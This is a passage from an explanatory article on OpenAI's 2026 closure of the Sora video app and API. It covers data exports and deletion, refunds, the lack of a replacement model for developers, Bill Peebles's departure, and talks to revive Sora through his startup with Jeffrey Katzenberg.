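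The same blogger was also annoyed that OpenAI had "wheeled" Sora "out the back door" when it had been one of the things that made a paid subscription worth keeping. The export could save old videos, but it didn't help customers who were paying to make new ones.

### What an export could save

OpenAI described the export only as a way to get "content you created in Sora". That should include a user's own clips, but OpenAI did not list the file's contents on the help page. It did not say whether users would also get their prompts, captions or comments, or whether the videos would carry the Sora watermark.

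Much of Sora's social side would have been hard to preserve in an export. A list of followers would have been of little use after the app closed. A chain of remixes might include clips by a dozen people, and if each could export only their own, someone would have to collect all the clips to rebuild it.

People were "co-owners" of any video that used their cameo, but the help page mentions only content that users created themselves. Anyone who wanted to keep videos that friends had made of them may have had to ask those friends for copies.

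Cameos were the least portable part of Sora. Even if the export included the original recording of a user's face and voice, users needed Sora 2 to turn it into a new scene, and they could no longer do that after the app closed.

### Whether OpenAI has deleted the data

OpenAI said it would "permanently delete any data associated with your use of Sora" once Sora had closed and any final export window had passed, but it gave no date. It said it would offer a window only "if we are able to", so it could delete the data without offering one.

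It is unclear whether OpenAI could start deleting users' data once the app had closed in April or had to wait until the API closed on 24 September. The Decoder understood that OpenAI would delete the data after all the deadlines had passed, which would mean the later date, but the help page could also mean the earlier one. Exports were still available in late August, which suggests that OpenAI had not deleted everything by then.

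OpenAI has not publicly announced a final export window or the start of deletion. In mid-November, its launch post for Sora 2 had a banner with a notice that the product was no longer available and a link to the help page, but no export deadline. A final window could have opened and closed without much public notice, because OpenAI planned to tell users about it by email.

In a similar case, OpenAI set a firm deadline of 30 August 2026 for users to save the pictures they had made in ChatGPT with DALL-E, its older image generator, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. People who aren't paying attention can miss a deadline like that, but everyone else at least knows how long they have.

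An export deadline would also have helped people who wanted OpenAI to delete their data. Sora held recordings of users' faces and voices, and the longer exports stayed open, the longer OpenAI might keep them. OpenAI could have served both these users and those who wanted to save their videos by keeping videos available for a fixed period and deleting cameos, the face and voice recordings, soon after the app closed, since nobody could use them there any more. OpenAI's published rule did not distinguish between videos and cameos.

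Deletion would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded or posted on TikTok and Instagram. OpenAI wrote the help page for account holders who wanted to retrieve their files, get a refund or use their credits. It had no advice for people who appeared in someone else's video without their consent.

### Refunds and unused credits

OpenAI did not describe a special refund for Sora users and referred those with refund questions to its normal procedure for ChatGPT subscriptions. Users with unspent credits bought for Sora could use them on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

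That offer was reasonable for a programmer who made videos on the side, but worth little to someone who had paid $4 just to make ten more clips. The amounts were usually small, and many buyers had probably used their credits already, since they had bought them to get past the free limit. Subscribers had more at stake, especially anyone paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro mainly to make videos.

### What developers had to do

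Developers had more time than app users, but their task was harder because OpenAI listed no replacement for the video API or any of the five Sora 2 model names. When OpenAI retires a model, it usually recommends another of its own. Developers who had used DALL-E 3, for example, could move to one of its newer image models.

OpenAI offered no replacement for Sora 2, a lack that VPNCentral called "a real planning gap". Developers who had used the model had to find another supplier, connect their software to it and rewrite prompts they had tuned for Sora 2. They also had to check the new supplier's prices and its rules about real people and copyrighted characters. Switching between two OpenAI text models, by contrast, may take little more than changing a name in the software and testing the results.

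Some developers got very little use out of what they built. One of the five model names referred to a version from December 2025, less than four months before the notice. Anyone who started a product around the features OpenAI added on 12 March learned 12 days later that they would have to move it.

Customers who used Sora 2 through Microsoft's cloud service faced an earlier shutdown date, 2 June. One customer asked Microsoft to wait until 24 September, as OpenAI was doing, because Sora 2 appeared to be the only video model the service hosted.

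Developers who already used a platform with several models had an easier time because they could switch to one of Sora's rivals. Those who had written their software only for OpenAI probably had the most difficulty.

### Bill Peebles's departure

On 17 April, nine days before the app closed, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former product chief who had gone on to lead its science project, announced his departure the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

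The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to continue Sora as a research project on world models, with the long-term goal of "automating the physical economy". Peebles had described a similar goal when the app was new, but he left as OpenAI was making that goal the team's main job, and his next company focused on films.

His co-founders were Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. Katzenberg used to run DreamWorks Animation and later founded Quibi, a service for short, professionally made videos, which launched and closed in 2020. He and Jaswa had also founded the technology investment firm WndrCo.

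The founders were already talking to potential investors in September, The Information reported, and 智东西 named Andreessen Horowitz among them.

In late September, Katzenberg also described plans to launch a studio that would use AI to produce animated films and television (Waxman, 2026, *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*). He argued that cheaper production would lead to more films and more work for the people who make them.

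It is unclear whether the studio and the company with Peebles are the same business. This matters to potential customers because a film company might hesitate to develop an unreleased project with a rival studio's software. A company that only sold tools would not have this problem.

### The talks to revive Sora

On 13 October, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let the new company adapt and sell Sora in return for shares. The report did not give the size of OpenAI's potential stake, and neither side had commented publicly, according to 智东西.

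Ordinary users would probably not get their app back. *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (Negi, 2026) explained that the plan pointed towards a specialized tool for professionals, though the company had not revealed what the tool would do. The published accounts mention only the model and do not say that the startup would receive users' videos or cameos.

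The main unsettled question was whether OpenAI would hand over Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to generate video. The startup could use the weights to run Sora on its own chips and train it further on film work. Otherwise it would probably depend on OpenAI to run the model, and OpenAI had closed Sora largely to free up chips for other products. A deal that included the weights would therefore be much more consistent with OpenAI's stated reason for leaving video.

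AI companies normally guard their weights closely, since anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. 智东西 wrote that it would be unsurprising for OpenAI to share Sora's weights, because Peebles already knew how the model worked and how the team had trained it. His knowledge makes sharing them less risky, but some risk remains. He might be able to help the startup build a similar model, but that would take time and many chips, whereas the weights would give it a working model immediately.

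Sora 2 was a year old by then and had fallen well behind its rivals by March. The startup could still build on it instead of starting from nothing, but film-makers would probably need longer, more consistent shots and closer control over them than the app had offered. The startup would also have to win over an industry that had protested about Sora 2 the previous October. A studio that had objected to the model's use of its characters might want to know what OpenAI had trained the model on before making a film with it.

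Deleting users' videos would not answer that question or change the model. OpenAI had listed user data among its broad sources of training material for Sora 2, and whatever a model learns from a video stays in its weights after the company deletes the file.

Ten days after the report of the talks, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* said that AI video was "enjoying a quiet renaissance" and that Katzenberg and Peebles were still preparing to launch their company. No agreement with OpenAI had become public by early December.
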